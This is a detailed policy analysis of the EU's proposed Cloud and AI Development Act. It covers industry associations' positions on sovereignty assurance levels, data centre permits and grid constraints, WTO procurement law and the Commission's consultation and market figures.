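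One Eurosmart amendment would let auditors reuse evidence from European cybersecurity certification. If a laboratory had already tested how a provider controls its administrators' access, the sovereignty auditor could rely on the result instead of repeating the test. This would save providers money wherever the two checks overlap, though a security laboratory's findings would rarely show who controls the company. However, the amendment says that recognition shall "neither require nor preclude" certification under the EU's cybersecurity law. This conflicts with Annex II, which would require such a certificate from level 2 upwards once the scheme exists. Eurosmart is unlikely to have intended to weaken that requirement.

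Some of Eurosmart's other amendments duplicate the draft or would loosen it. Eurosmart says the proposal has no provision for maintaining the annexes and asks for a review at least every three years, but Article 16 already sets a maximum interval of 18 months. It also says nothing ensures compliance after recognition and asks for annual audits at levels 3 and 4, although Article 20 already provides for an annual review at levels 2, 3 and 4. The request for accredited auditors would add a new requirement, because the proposal demands proven expertise but does not require a national accreditation body to confirm it. Accreditation would make audits more consistent, and it would probably also favour established laboratories such as Eurosmart's members.

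Eurosmart is stricter than CISPE on foreign control. It wants to close level 3 to every provider under third-country control, including those from associated third countries, and to delete the clause that lets a public body send customer data outside the EU at levels 2 and 3. To close level 3, it would rewrite Article 18 so that the Commission approved countries for levels 1 and 2 instead. The draft lets providers from any country seek those levels without such approval. Read literally, the amendment could go far beyond its stated purpose, making approval a condition for the lower levels too and shutting US-owned providers out of the public market until the Commission approved the United States.

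Extending the rules to the private sector, as Nextcloud requests, could bring it customers there too, since it also sells its software to businesses. Under the draft, private companies would face such rules only if the Commission imposed them on critical sectors.

Eurosmart's amendment to Article 31, one possible form of a binding extension, would require private companies in highly critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, to assess their use of the cloud and buy only level 3 or 4 services for their essential operations. This would be stricter than the rule for the state, because a national assessment could assign level 2 to a ministry's public-order activity, while a bank could not use level 2 for its essential operations. The amendment also lacks the exemptions that public buyers would have when no suitable service is available or the cost is disproportionate, and it sets no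 transition period. A power company that ran its billing and grid planning on an American cloud could therefore be in breach before any suitable European service had passed an audit.

There is still a good case for covering some private companies. A long outage at a bank or a grid operator can harm the public as much as one at a ministry, and private contracts would give European providers more revenue to invest. Lawmakers could begin by making only the assessment compulsory. Companies would then have to find out which of their essential services a foreign government could interrupt, but would not have to move them before alternatives were available.

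## Position statements from data centre operators and general digital industry associations

Data centre operators, unlike cloud suppliers, care most about Articles 10 to 15 of the proposal, which would speed up permits in chosen areas, support selected projects and have the Commission monitor capacity.

### Acceleration zones and strategic projects

Under Article 10, a member state where companies are deploying data centre capacity would have to designate at least one data centre acceleration zone within six months of the law taking effect. It would have to consider available electricity and network connections, possible uses for waste heat, and whether a former industrial site could be used instead of open land. The article does not define how much deployment would trigger this duty, so a country with very little might be exempt, which would work against the Commission's aim of spreading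 capacity more evenly. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 65% of the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

The state would carry out environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and then issue one baseline permit. A company building there would need further permits only for matters the baseline permit did not cover, such as those specific to its installation. A single information point would help it with every authorisation. The permit procedure could take at most 12 months, whereas the Commission had considered 18 months in its impact assessment.

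The time limit would start only once the applicant had submitted a "comprehensive application", so an authority could gain time by arguing that documents were missing. Article 13 also does not state what would happen if the authority missed the deadline.

Article 14 would let the Commission designate individual data centres as strategic projects. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

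- It supports essential public services, such as healthcare or research.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major local shortage of computing capacity and contributes to the local economy.

The benefit would be mainly financial. Member states could support these projects within the EU's state aid rules, and EU programmes could fund them. Markeviciute writes that they would also get the 12-month limit on permits, but Article 13 applies that limit only to projects in acceleration zones. The mistake is understandable, because Article 13 also calls those projects "strategic", but in the sense of a separate regulation on environmental assessments.

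The sustainability conditions are modest. Article 11 would make member states use existing EU indicators when they set requirements for data centres in a zone, but it sets no minimum performance. It would also require them to prevent companies from reserving land or power speculatively. The European Commission says large cloud companies have been acquiring land and reserving energy capacity without building on the sites. The rule could therefore help smaller European providers find space.

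### What tripling capacity would involve

The proposal's opening memorandum includes the aim of tripling capacity in five to seven years, but Articles 10 to 15 set no target. The Commission had considered requiring member states to reach a joint target by 2035, but Article 15 would only require the Commission to monitor capacity, demand and the gap between them.

The industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can use. The Commission's impact assessment put the EU's installed capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. Tripling that would bring it to about 37 gigawatts. Without a new law, the Commission expects capacity to grow by 12% a year, which would triple it in just under ten years. The proposal would have to raise annual growth to about 17% to triple capacity in seven years, or about 25% to do so in five.

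The Commission expects data centre demand to grow slightly faster than supply, leaving a gap of 19 gigawatts by 2036 if policy does not change. Its scenarios range from 12 to 23 gigawatts, but that range may be too narrow. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned that forecasts of data centre demand are fundamentally uncertain because a breakthrough in software or hardware could overturn them.

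The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of the demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. Neither the zones nor the strategic projects have an ownership condition, so much of the new space could go to the hyperscalers rather than to European providers. A public body that needs level 3 would benefit from those buildings only if a provider that qualified for level 3 rented space in them.

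### EUDCA's welcome and its conditions

EUDCA supported almost every element of these rules in its statement of 5 June. It welcomed the zones, the information points and the strategic projects, and asked for expert task forces to help member states carry out their national strategies. It considers access to funding and state aid key to the strategic projects. In earlier feedback to the Commission, it had already backed the tripling of capacity and gave the deadline as 2030, which matches only the fastest version of the Commission's timetable.

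EUDCA's support is in line with the views of the 30 data centre operators the Commission consulted in 2025, of whom 97% favoured faster approval for strategic or critical projects and 83% wanted a one-stop shop for permits. The association did not comment on the ban on speculative reservations, a rule that could restrain some of its members' largest tenants.

EUDCA also praised the proposal for giving faster procedures to projects that meet high environmental standards, but the permit rules would benefit every project in a zone, regardless of its efficiency, unless the member state added its own requirements. High sustainability is one of the five criteria for strategic projects, and a project could qualify without it.

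However, EUDCA wants any such standards to take account of local circumstances. A data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Helsinki, so a single limit on energy or water use would favour the north. A one-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling can use up to 25.5 million litres of water a year, according to the Commission's impact assessment. EUDCA asks for access to non-potable water for cooling, which would reduce the use of drinking water, though some data centres in dry regions would still draw on rivers.

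Its other conditions for success are consistent definitions across the EU, more investment in electricity grids, training for workers and access to renewable energy. In separate recommendations, EUDCA calls for better cross-border connections, smarter grid management and more storage.

The proposal could do little about the grids. Member states would analyse the energy needs of their zones and have grid operators take the results into account, but only "where appropriate". None of the six articles would fund power lines or lower the price of electricity, which makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs. Industrial users in the EU pay about €0.19 per kilowatt-hour, roughly twice the American price. Prices within the EU range from €0.10 in Finland to €0.30 in Ireland, so they may matter more to an investor than how quickly a country issues permits.

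### Permits and the wait for electricity

Markeviciute argues that construction is the main bottleneck, because few specialised builders hold the necessary certifications and even modest facilities can take years to build. She is right that permits are often not the main obstacle, but the Commission's figures suggest that the electricity grid is. Connecting a data centre to the grid takes three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain. In Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin it takes seven to ten years, and some projects have faced delays of up to 13 years.

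If a company applied for its permits and grid connection on the same day, received the permits after 12 months and then built for two years, the building would be ready three years after it applied.

| Site | Wait for the grid | Permits and construction | What delays the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin | 7–10 years | 3 years | The grid, by 4–7 years |
| Italy or Spain | 3–5 years | 3 years | The grid, by up to 2 years |
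| Former industrial site with a sufficient connection | Much shorter | 3 years | Permits and construction |

Cutting the permit procedure from two years to one would not make data centres in Frankfurt open any sooner. A shorter procedure would help most at old industrial sites, which member states are to prefer under Article 10. But the European Commission warns that the existing connections at such sites can be too weak for large data centres.

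Speeding up the paperwork for grid connections would not solve the problem either. The European Commission excludes grid connection permits from the baseline permit in recital 41, and it attributes the long waits to congestion, meaning the lines cannot carry more power. Under EU rules amended in 2024, applicants should already hear within three months how the grid operator is handling their request.

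In a text on permits for energy projects, the European Commission says a transmission grid project takes around ten years to complete, with more than half of that time spent on permits. For a data centre in a congested area, the most important permit may therefore be for a power line many kilometres away. A separate set of EU measures, the Grids Package, covers permits for power lines. Money is another constraint. Eurelectric (2026), which represents the European electricity industry, says annual investment in local distribution grids must double to as much as €67 billion.

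Where the grid cannot expand in time, authorities have sometimes stopped new connections. A de facto moratorium in Dublin has reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of planned data centre investment. Some operators are considering generating their own electricity, in some cases with gas turbines, which would let them start operating sooner but increase their emissions.

German organisations have reached similar conclusions. An alliance of data centre companies within eco calls grid connection capacity the greatest bottleneck. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (2026), Germany's digital ministry, lists securing and speeding up grid connections as the first goal of its data centre strategy. Bitkom (2026) puts more of the blame on the application process for connections, which it describes as slow, opaque and inconsistent. It welcomes a German plan to stop allocating capacity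 purely on a first-come, first-served basis. That could help even before anyone builds new lines, because projects that are ready to start would no longer have to wait behind ones that may never go ahead.

Bitkom has also drafted a change to German law. *Rechenzentren schneller bauen. Digitale Souveränität stärken* (2026) proposes declaring critical-infrastructure data centres to be in the "overriding public interest" until the end of 2030. This status, which German telecommunications networks already have, gives a project more weight when authorities balance it against other interests. Bitkom's change would cover data centres of at least 3.5 megawatts, including their grid connections and emergency power. The proposed Act would give projects in acceleration zones the highest status available in national law, whereas Bitkom's change would apply throughout Germany and would not depend on the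 EU adopting the Act.

### Associations with divided memberships

Faster permits and grid connections suit nearly everyone in the digital industry. It is harder for an association to take a position on the four Union assurance levels when they would help some of its members and hurt others. A German cloud provider could gain customers from the ban on third-country control at level 3, while the German subsidiary of an American provider would lose them.

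Bitkom has members in both positions. Before the Commission drafted the law, Bitkom's *Cloud & AI Development Act* (2025) called it "necessary and timely". In the summary of its position on the published proposal, Bitkom asks that the levels be based on risk and reflect how sensitive each use is. It also wants objective, transparent and verifiable criteria, and openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework".

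Rival companies can all support these principles because they concern how to test a service and leave open who should pass. The draft also partly meets them. National risk assessments would match the levels to particular activities, and Article 18 would open level 3 to providers from associated third countries. The remaining disagreement is about which partners to trust, and Bitkom's summary names none. Bitkom's proposal for data centres is more specific, with a size threshold, an end date and wording for the law. A summary is bound to be less detailed, but the difference may also reflect that Bitkom's members have less reason to disagree about data centres.

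eco took a firmer line on 3 June, though it was responding to a reported draft. It wants requirements that experts can verify technically, covering security, data protection, legal clarity, interoperability and economic performance. Blanket questions about a provider's origin should not decide the matter. At the same time, eco accepts that access to data and governmental influence are legitimate concerns.

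These two views are hard to reconcile. A technical test of a service cannot settle whether a US court may order its provider to hand over data, because that depends partly on who owns the company. Level 2 comes close to what eco wants, because it would test a foreign-owned provider's safeguards instead of excluding the provider.

eco also dislikes the idea of the Commission listing trustworthy countries, but simply deleting Article 18 would make matters worse for foreign providers, since none of them could then reach level 3. To get what it wants, eco would have to ask lawmakers to replace the ban on third-country control at that level with a test of safeguards. Bitkom's request for openness to trusted partners, by contrast, could work through the list.

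Like Gaia-X, eco and Bitkom prefer to cooperate with outside partners under rules that customers can check. eco's emphasis on open standards and easy switching is especially close to Gaia-X's argument. All three have reasons to keep non-European companies involved, since Gaia-X and Bitkom have them as members and eco considers global providers important to the competitiveness of European businesses. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that openness would make public services safer.

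The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized digital companies, wants all public purchases of cloud services to require outside audits, data storage in the EU and restrictions on third-country control. It also wants a binding European preference. The plan would cost some of its members money, because small providers would have to pay for an audit before selling to the public sector and could no longer rely on a self-assessment that every country accepts automatically. The Alliance presumably expects the extra contracts to be worth more than the audits cost.

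DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels federation of national digital associations and large European and American technology companies, has a questionnaire on the Act called *Quick take on CADA*. It asks whether the federation should accept the ownership requirement at level 4, seek to have it rewritten or seek to have the whole level deleted. Respondents can also choose up to three priorities for lobbying. Several options would loosen level 4 or limit its use, and another would oppose extending the rules to private critical infrastructure, which would spare business customers the cost of changing providers. None would make the levels stricter, although respondents can write in their own answer or choose to leave the Act alone.

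Two of DIGITALEUROPE's options misdescribe the draft. One would "keep" a route into level 4 for trusted allies, but the draft contains no such route, because Article 18 applies only to level 3. The other would replace the ownership requirement with a ban on third-country control, but the draft already uses control as its test. A company that holds most of a provider's shares will normally control it, so the change would make little difference unless lawmakers also narrowed the definition of control.

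Another question in the questionnaire is whether the Act would help to triple data centre capacity. Of the possible answers, "helps, but only alongside other factors" best fits the figures on grid connections. DIGITALEUROPE gives grid, power and capital as examples of these factors. The priorities that respondents can choose from include a fast track for grid connections, with deadlines. Deadlines could speed up the handling of applications, but a grid operator with no spare capacity could meet a deadline by refusing the connection.

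## The objection that the proposal discriminates against non-European suppliers

The ban on third-country control divides the members of Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE, but CCIA Europe can oppose it with little risk of internal disagreement. Its parent association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*, and the ban would affect all three.

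CCIA Europe argued on 3 June that the Commission would exclude trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised. It said public bodies would have fewer products to choose from, while a share of demand would be reserved for less competitive suppliers. In its view, international providers would have to reorganise around conflicting political ideas of sovereignty without making anyone's data safer. It also predicted that the market would fragment, because each of the 27 member states would decide which level each activity needs.

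The complaint about company structure is accurate. *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, also finds that the level a provider can reach depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction. If an American-owned company with excellent security and a Dutch-owned one with adequate security both passed the level 2 audit, only the Dutch-owned company could go on to level 3. The American-owned company could not qualify by improving its encryption.

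The prediction that the proposal would fragment the market is weaker, because recognition in one member state would be valid in all of them. Today, a provider may need a separate national certificate for each market. Member states could still assign different levels to the same activity. This would complicate an American provider's sales planning, but much less than 27 sets of criteria would.

### How CCIA Europe's demands changed

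When the Commission consulted on the planned law in July 2025, CCIA Europe (2025) sent 12 recommendations, beginning with faster permits for data centres. In June 2026 it urged the Parliament and the Council to abandon the proposal. Its position paper of 8 October 2026, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), has a more accommodating title. On 13 October, as telecoms ministers met in Dublin, the association listed the changes it wanted in a press release, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (2026).

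| Subject | 3 June | 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal as a whole | Abandon it | "Fundamentally overhaul" it |
| Ownership and staff | Replace exclusion by origin with technical security criteria | Replace rules on corporate origin and staff nationality with technical safeguards based on risk |
| Scope of the sovereignty rules | No specific limit | Only sensitive workloads with a demonstrated public-order risk |
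| Article 18 (associated third countries) | Calls the conditions impossible but suggests no others | Exempt trusted partners that have bilateral procurement commitments with the EU |
| Article 31 (private companies) | Full legislative scrutiny before any extension | Warns of €80 billion in costs |

CCIA called for abandoning the proposal in its June statement, but in the same statement its policy manager, Mitchell Rutledge, asked lawmakers to "fundamentally revisit" the sovereignty framework. In the letter to ministers that it published on 8 June, CCIA asked only for a revision, so its position changed less than it appears. The Tech Council of Australia, the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association and the Japan Association of New Economy also signed the letter, so the objection is not purely American.

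Lawmakers could turn the October demands into amendments more easily than the June ones. But if technical safeguards replaced every test of corporate origin, as one demand proposes, no country would need the exemption from Article 18 that another seeks. The exemption makes more sense as a fallback in case the ownership test survives. It would help the association's allies more clearly than its largest members. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have trade agreements with the EU that cover procurement, while the United States relies mainly on a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement with many parties.

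The €115 billion in the October headline is an estimate of what the sovereignty rules would cost over ten years. It comes from a study that CCIA Europe commissioned from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, and is about six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. ECIPE reaches €80 billion of this total by assuming that the Commission would extend the rules to private companies and apply them to a quarter of the cloud workloads of essential businesses, such as banks and energy suppliers. It puts the direct cost to public budgets at €33.3 billion, less than twice the Commission's upper estimate.

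Rutledge goes too far in calling the private costs "inevitable", because the Commission might never use its power under Article 31. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also treats the extension to private companies as something the Commission could do later. CCIA Europe's June request that lawmakers delete the power was a better answer to the risk, because the Commission would then have to propose a new law before imposing anything on private companies.

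### BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the State Department

BSA, whose members have included Microsoft, responded more mildly than CCIA Europe on 3 June. Thomas Boué, who runs its policy work in Europe, accepted the Commission's concerns but objected that the remedies go "considerably further than security policy".

Besides the ownership rules, BSA opposes data localisation, procurement rules that favour particular technologies and supply chains, and the Commission's broad powers to tighten the requirements later. The localisation complaint applies even at level 1, where data would have to stay in the EU by default. French providers would have to follow that rule too, so it is better evidence of cost than of discrimination. The complaint about later changes is stronger, because a US-owned provider could spend heavily on passing the level 2 audit and the Commission could then amend the criteria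 by delegated act.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made the nationality argument more bluntly. In a piece for the Chamber on 15 June, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) described the proposal as industrial policy for national champions and predicted higher prices for governments and slower innovation, but gave no figures. A month later, in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) complained more narrowly that Europe was shutting American firms out of sensitive cloud work. This complaint is closer to the proposal's text, because the ownership ban would not affect less sensitive contracts.

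The US government has responded through its diplomats. In July, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a State Department cable instructing envoys to counter the idea that Washington can remotely switch off American technology abroad. On 23 November Rubio, the secretary of state, sent diplomats a memo instructing them to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. Reuters reviewed the memo, which is not public. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with other governments, according to *Reuters* (EconoTimes, 2026). Rubio also warned that French cloud certification and a draft EU law, presumably the Cloud and AI Development Act, could bar US firms from some government contracts, according to *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

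European governments had a recent reason to doubt the July assurance. On 12 June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all non-US users from its two most advanced models, according to ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*. The episode shows that the US government can interrupt a service Europeans use. It supports the proposal's remedy less strongly, because the assurance levels grade how an AI system is hosted and would not have kept those models available.

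### Which suppliers would lose which contracts

The ownership ban would apply only at levels 3 and 4, which the Commission expects to cover about a tenth of public-sector workloads. CCIA Europe's claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is therefore wrong about the lower levels, where CISPE complains that hyperscalers would qualify too easily.

How much American providers would lose depends largely on the level 2 audit. The Commission expects another 20% of workloads to need that level. American providers would lose access to about 10% of public-sector workloads if auditors accept the safeguards of US-owned services, and about 30% if no US-owned service can pass. The share of spending could differ, since sensitive systems may cost more to run than ordinary ones.

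The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) expects pressure to move more activities up the scale. European providers would face less competition at the higher levels, so they have a reason to argue for them, and the Commission could overrule a country that chose too low a level. Ministries that pay for the services have a reason to prefer lower levels. Public bodies could also use the exemptions to buy an American service without recognition. Open Future's report *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market to European alternatives.

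A hyperscaler could not avoid the ban by selling through a subsidiary registered in the EU, because indirect control counts too. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, operates through German companies with staff in the EU, but Amazon owns them, so the service could apply for level 2 but not level 3. To enter the level 3 market, an American company would have to give up control, perhaps by licensing its technology to a European-owned operator. It could still earn licence fees, but the operator would hold the contract with the customer.

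### Ownership as a measure of risk

The Polish lawyer whom Markeviciute cites as "Mikolaj Barcenciewicz" is Mikołaj Barczentewicz, who writes for ICLE. On 18 May, before the Commission had published its text, his *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) argued for a risk-based law. Such a law would start from what could go wrong in a particular use and which safeguards would prevent it, rather than shut out every supplier of a certain kind, such as all foreign-owned companies. Denmark had made a similar request in March, asking for the law to target critical uses rather than the origin of providers, according to *EU cloud law needs risk-based approach to digital sovereignty, Denmark urges* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

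Barczentewicz was less critical of the published proposal than the Euronews article suggests. In his later brief for ICLE, he credits the proposal with a risk-based structure and directs most of his criticism at levels 3 and 4. He accepts that an EU-only rule could make sense for a narrow core of government functions, if those governments are willing to pay more and do without the best AI.

His main evidence against relying on ownership comes from Ontario, where a court ordered the French provider OVH to hand over information about subscribers, even though OVH stored it in France and elsewhere abroad. The court claimed jurisdiction because OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVH is appealing. Its French ownership did not prevent the order, and customers of any European provider with business abroad could face the same problem.

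Barczentewicz would rely more on encryption keys that only the customer holds, and he finds a gap in the proposal. The unfinished EUCS cybersecurity certificate would require such keys without exception only at its "high" grade, and the proposal would demand that grade only at level 4. A level 3 provider could therefore be entirely European-owned and still able to decrypt a hospital's files. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring such keys from level 2 upwards wherever confidentiality is essential.

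Encryption keys offer less protection while a computer is processing the data. Some processors can shield data during processing, but researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly defeated this protection. American companies also control much of the technology.

Ownership still matters in some cases. American courts have much less leverage over a European-owned provider with no business in the United States, and no American parent could order it to stop a service. Barczentewicz calls a shutdown ordered by a parent company the strongest case for rules on control, though he considers it a small part of the overall risk. In its impact assessment, which he quotes, the Commission also warns that a binding foreign request can compel even an exceptionally well-protected provider to give access. A European-owned service whose customers hold the encryption keys would be safer than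 a service with only one of these protections.

The citizenship rule for staff at levels 3 and 4 is harder to justify. Barczentewicz argues that a vetted and cleared citizen of an allied country poses less insider risk than an unvetted EU citizen. Yet the criteria would require a security clearance only for handling classified information. Requiring clearances more widely, and accepting those of allied states, would address the risk more directly and remove one reason to call the proposal discriminatory.

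His alternative to the ownership test would also consider origin. He wants Article 18 to separate allies from adversaries based on whether a government is likely to use a provider against Europe and whether the provider could realistically resist. A Chinese-owned company would probably fail because of its home country, however good its security. The Commission would also have to judge how likely the United States is to coerce Europe, and its answer might change after each American election.

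### Whether Article 18 offers a way in

CCIA Europe says that no major technology-producing nation meets the conditions of Article 18, "including the European Union itself". The EU does not have to meet them, but one condition has a drafting problem. It says that an associated third country may not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, yet the EU and most other advanced economies restrict some technology exports for security reasons. Read literally, the condition could exclude Japan because it controls exports of chipmaking equipment, though Japan could pass if the condition covers only restrictions that affect supplies to the EU.

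ICLE also finds the condition inconsistent with the EU's foreign policy. On the day the Commission published the proposal, the EU moved to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals against China. The initiative depends on the kind of export controls that might be disqualifying under Article 18.

Providers from Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would have a better chance of qualifying under Article 18, because those countries already have adequacy decisions on data protection. Australia has no such decision, so its providers could not qualify at present. The United States has only a partial adequacy decision, and the CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls on AI chips are further obstacles, so removing one of them would not be enough. Article 18 might therefore admit a Swiss or Japanese provider to level 3, but it offers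 very little to the three US hyperscalers.

Providers from an associated country could also lose level 3 suddenly, while public bodies are using their services. The EU's highest court has twice annulled arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and a similar ruling against another country would remove one of the conditions for its associated status.

### What trade law allows

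The European Commission describes the framework as "non-discriminatory" and "fully consistent" with the EU's international commitments, and says it will secure market access for companies from partner countries that meet the required levels. The same written conditions would apply to American and Japanese companies, but at level 3 only foreign-owned companies would need the Commission to approve their home country. Under trade law, that is a difference in treatment, and the EU would need an exception to justify it.

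ICLE bases its trade argument on the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which bars a country that has opened a sector from treating foreign services less favourably than similar domestic ones. The argument is weak for most of the proposal, because GATS exempts services that governments buy for their own use from this rule. It would be much stronger if the Commission used Article 31 to restrict what banks or energy companies could buy, because purchases by private companies are not exempt.

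For public contracts, the more relevant treaty is the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement. It binds only the WTO members that have joined it, including the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom. Each party lists the public bodies and services whose contracts it will open to suppliers from the others, and the contract values above which the rules apply. The EU's list includes computer services. Its threshold is 130,000 special drawing rights (an IMF unit), or roughly €140,000, for central government and higher for regional and local bodies.

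Within those limits, the EU may not treat suppliers from the other parties less favourably than its own. The agreement also forbids treating one locally established supplier worse than another because of its degree of foreign ownership. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary is locally established, and the level 3 ban would treat it worse than an Irish-owned rival because of its foreign ownership. But the subsidiary's rights may be narrower than this suggests, because the EU's commitments on services are partly reciprocal and the United States has kept some data-processing services out of the agreement.

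The agreement has an exception for procurement that is indispensable for national security or defence, and governments have wide discretion in using it. The EU could rely on this exception for a defence ministry's planning platform, but less easily for a hospital's patient records, which would probably require the separate exception for measures necessary to protect public order.

This probably explains why the proposal ties levels 2, 3 and 4 to public-order activities. That wording lets the Commission argue that the ownership ban applies only where the treaty permits an exception. It also limits how far member states could safely extend the ban. If a country classed a booking system for municipal sports halls as a public-order activity, it would struggle to defend excluding a Canadian supplier.

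Even for a hospital, the EU would have to show that the ban was necessary and not a disguised restriction on trade. A challenger could argue that level 2 safeguards and customer-held keys would protect the records with less harm to foreign suppliers. Both sides could cite the Commission's impact assessment, which warns about binding requests but also acknowledges that encryption and similar measures can limit foreign access whatever the provider's jurisdiction.

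Article 32 may be more vulnerable than the ownership ban because it would give bidders credit for European software and hardware even where public order is not at stake. The procurement agreement bars public bodies from imposing conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content, or considering them when awarding contracts. Limiting the credit to 15 points out of 120 would reduce its effect but would not obviously make it lawful. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by giving equal credit to goods and services from the agreement's other parties, although this would defeat much of the article's purpose. BSA's complaint about favoured supply chains comes closest to raising this problem, but neither BSA nor CCIA Europe mentioned the agreement in its statement of 3 June.

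## Consultation results, market figures and independent analyses

The European Commission asked the public what a cloud law should contain a year before companies and governments began to argue over the published text. It received 436 responses between April and July 2025, according to the memorandum it attached to the proposal. Of these, 243 were answers to an online questionnaire and 193 were replies to a call for evidence, which invited longer position papers.

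### Who answered the consultation

In its impact assessment, the European Commission reports separate results for 49 large companies, 30 data centre operators and 17 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). These groups account for at most 96 of the 243 questionnaires. Citizens, public authorities and academic institutions also took part.

SMEs and large companies disagreed most about sovereignty:

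| Measure | Support among 17 SMEs | Support among 49 large companies |
|---|---|---|
| A sovereignty and resilience criterion for public buyers | 88% | 31% |
| Support for open-source software | 82% | 55% |
| Guidelines with standard criteria for public buyers | 82% | 39% |
| Tax incentives for sustainable technology | 76% | 39% |
| Research funding and other measures on data centre energy | 71% | 59% |
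| Faster approval of strategic projects | 70% | 81% |

Public authorities' views were closer to those of the SMEs. Of the authorities that replied, 77% wanted the sovereignty criterion and 85% wanted the guidelines. Among all respondents, 53% supported the criterion.

These percentages cannot measure what the industry thinks, because the respondents chose themselves. A cloud company that expects to win or lose contracts has more reason to spend a day on the form than a firm that rents a little storage. An association with thousands of members may count as one response, yet a company can reply in its own name and through several associations. An organisation could also answer both the questionnaire and the call for evidence, so the 436 responses may have come from fewer than 436 respondents.

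The sample was also small. The 88% represents about 15 of 17 SMEs, so one supporter more or fewer would have moved the figure by six points. Even if the Commission had picked the 17 at random, true support among SMEs could have been anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

Respondents answered before the four Union assurance levels existed, and a criterion "ensuring sovereignty, autonomy, resilience" could mean very different things. CISPE might have had a ban on foreign control in mind, and eco a technical test. The answers are therefore not evidence of support for, or opposition to, the levels in the proposal.

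The consultation is more useful as a record of arguments. More than 60 position papers stressed the importance of public procurement, and several respondents saw the state as a possible anchor customer, as IONOS did a year later. Some companies and associations, especially from outside the EU, already objected to judging providers by where they are headquartered. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists cloud providers as supporters of the mandatory sovereignty and procurement measures, but also notes that non-EU providers want an open market. The support it lists does not represent the whole industry, since fewer than a third of the large companies had backed a sovereignty criterion.

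### Market shares

European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, but their sales still grew. The global market has expanded by around 35% a year since 2016, and at that rate a company's revenue would more than double in five years even if its market share halved.

The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each hold 2% of the market. In mid-2024 the six biggest sellers of cloud infrastructure and platforms in Europe were all American: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Salesforce and IBM.

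Estimates of the three hyperscalers' combined share vary slightly. The Commission wrote "over 70%" in the proposal's memorandum and "around 70%" in the impact assessment, while Gaia-X puts the share close to 65%. Differences in date and coverage could explain the gap. The three companies held about two-thirds of the European market in 2021 and 67% of the world market in mid-2024, so 65% would roughly fit an older European figure or a global one. The ranking the Commission uses covers infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds, and including finished software would give a different result.

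That ranking comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research company. Meyers (2026) gives almost the same shares in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, an analysis for the think tank Centre for European Reform, but he links to a report on Synergy's research, so his figures don't independently confirm the Commission's.

Market-wide revenue is also an imperfect guide to dependence in the public sector, the part of the market that the proposal would regulate. The best figure for public-sector dependence comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied more than half of the 1,588 cloud services it examined in the Dutch central government.

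The Commission's explanation of the decline partly supports CCIA Europe's claim that the proposal would reserve demand for less competitive suppliers. Amazon offers around 200 services, and OVHcloud and Scaleway about 80 each, so a customer who wants everything from one supplier will usually choose Amazon. But most businesses use basic services such as email, file storage, databases and computing power, and the Commission considers European providers' core services equal in quality. It finds European providers weaker in AI platforms, data analysis tools and software that runs without the customer managing a server. CCIA Europe's claim is therefore stronger for a ministry that wants to build AI tools than for one that needs to store files.

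The difference in spending will make the gaps hard to close. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud's capital spending for its whole 2025 financial year was €361 million.

### How the Commission estimated demand for each level

Much of the dispute over market access is based on the Commission's estimate that 70% of public-sector uses would need only level 1 and 10% would need level 3 or 4. The Commission illustrates the split with an imaginary public water company. Its payroll, billing and helpdesk could run at level 1, but the systems that monitor the water and warn of emergencies would need level 2 or higher.

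The evidence behind the percentages is thin. The Commission discussed the question with three public authorities representing about 200 contracting authorities, or roughly 3% of the 6,400 public bodies that it estimates work in highly critical sectors. It reached the 6,400 by assuming that a fifth of the 160,000 organisations covered by NIS2 belong to the most critical group, and that a fifth of those are public. The first fraction is extrapolated from French data.

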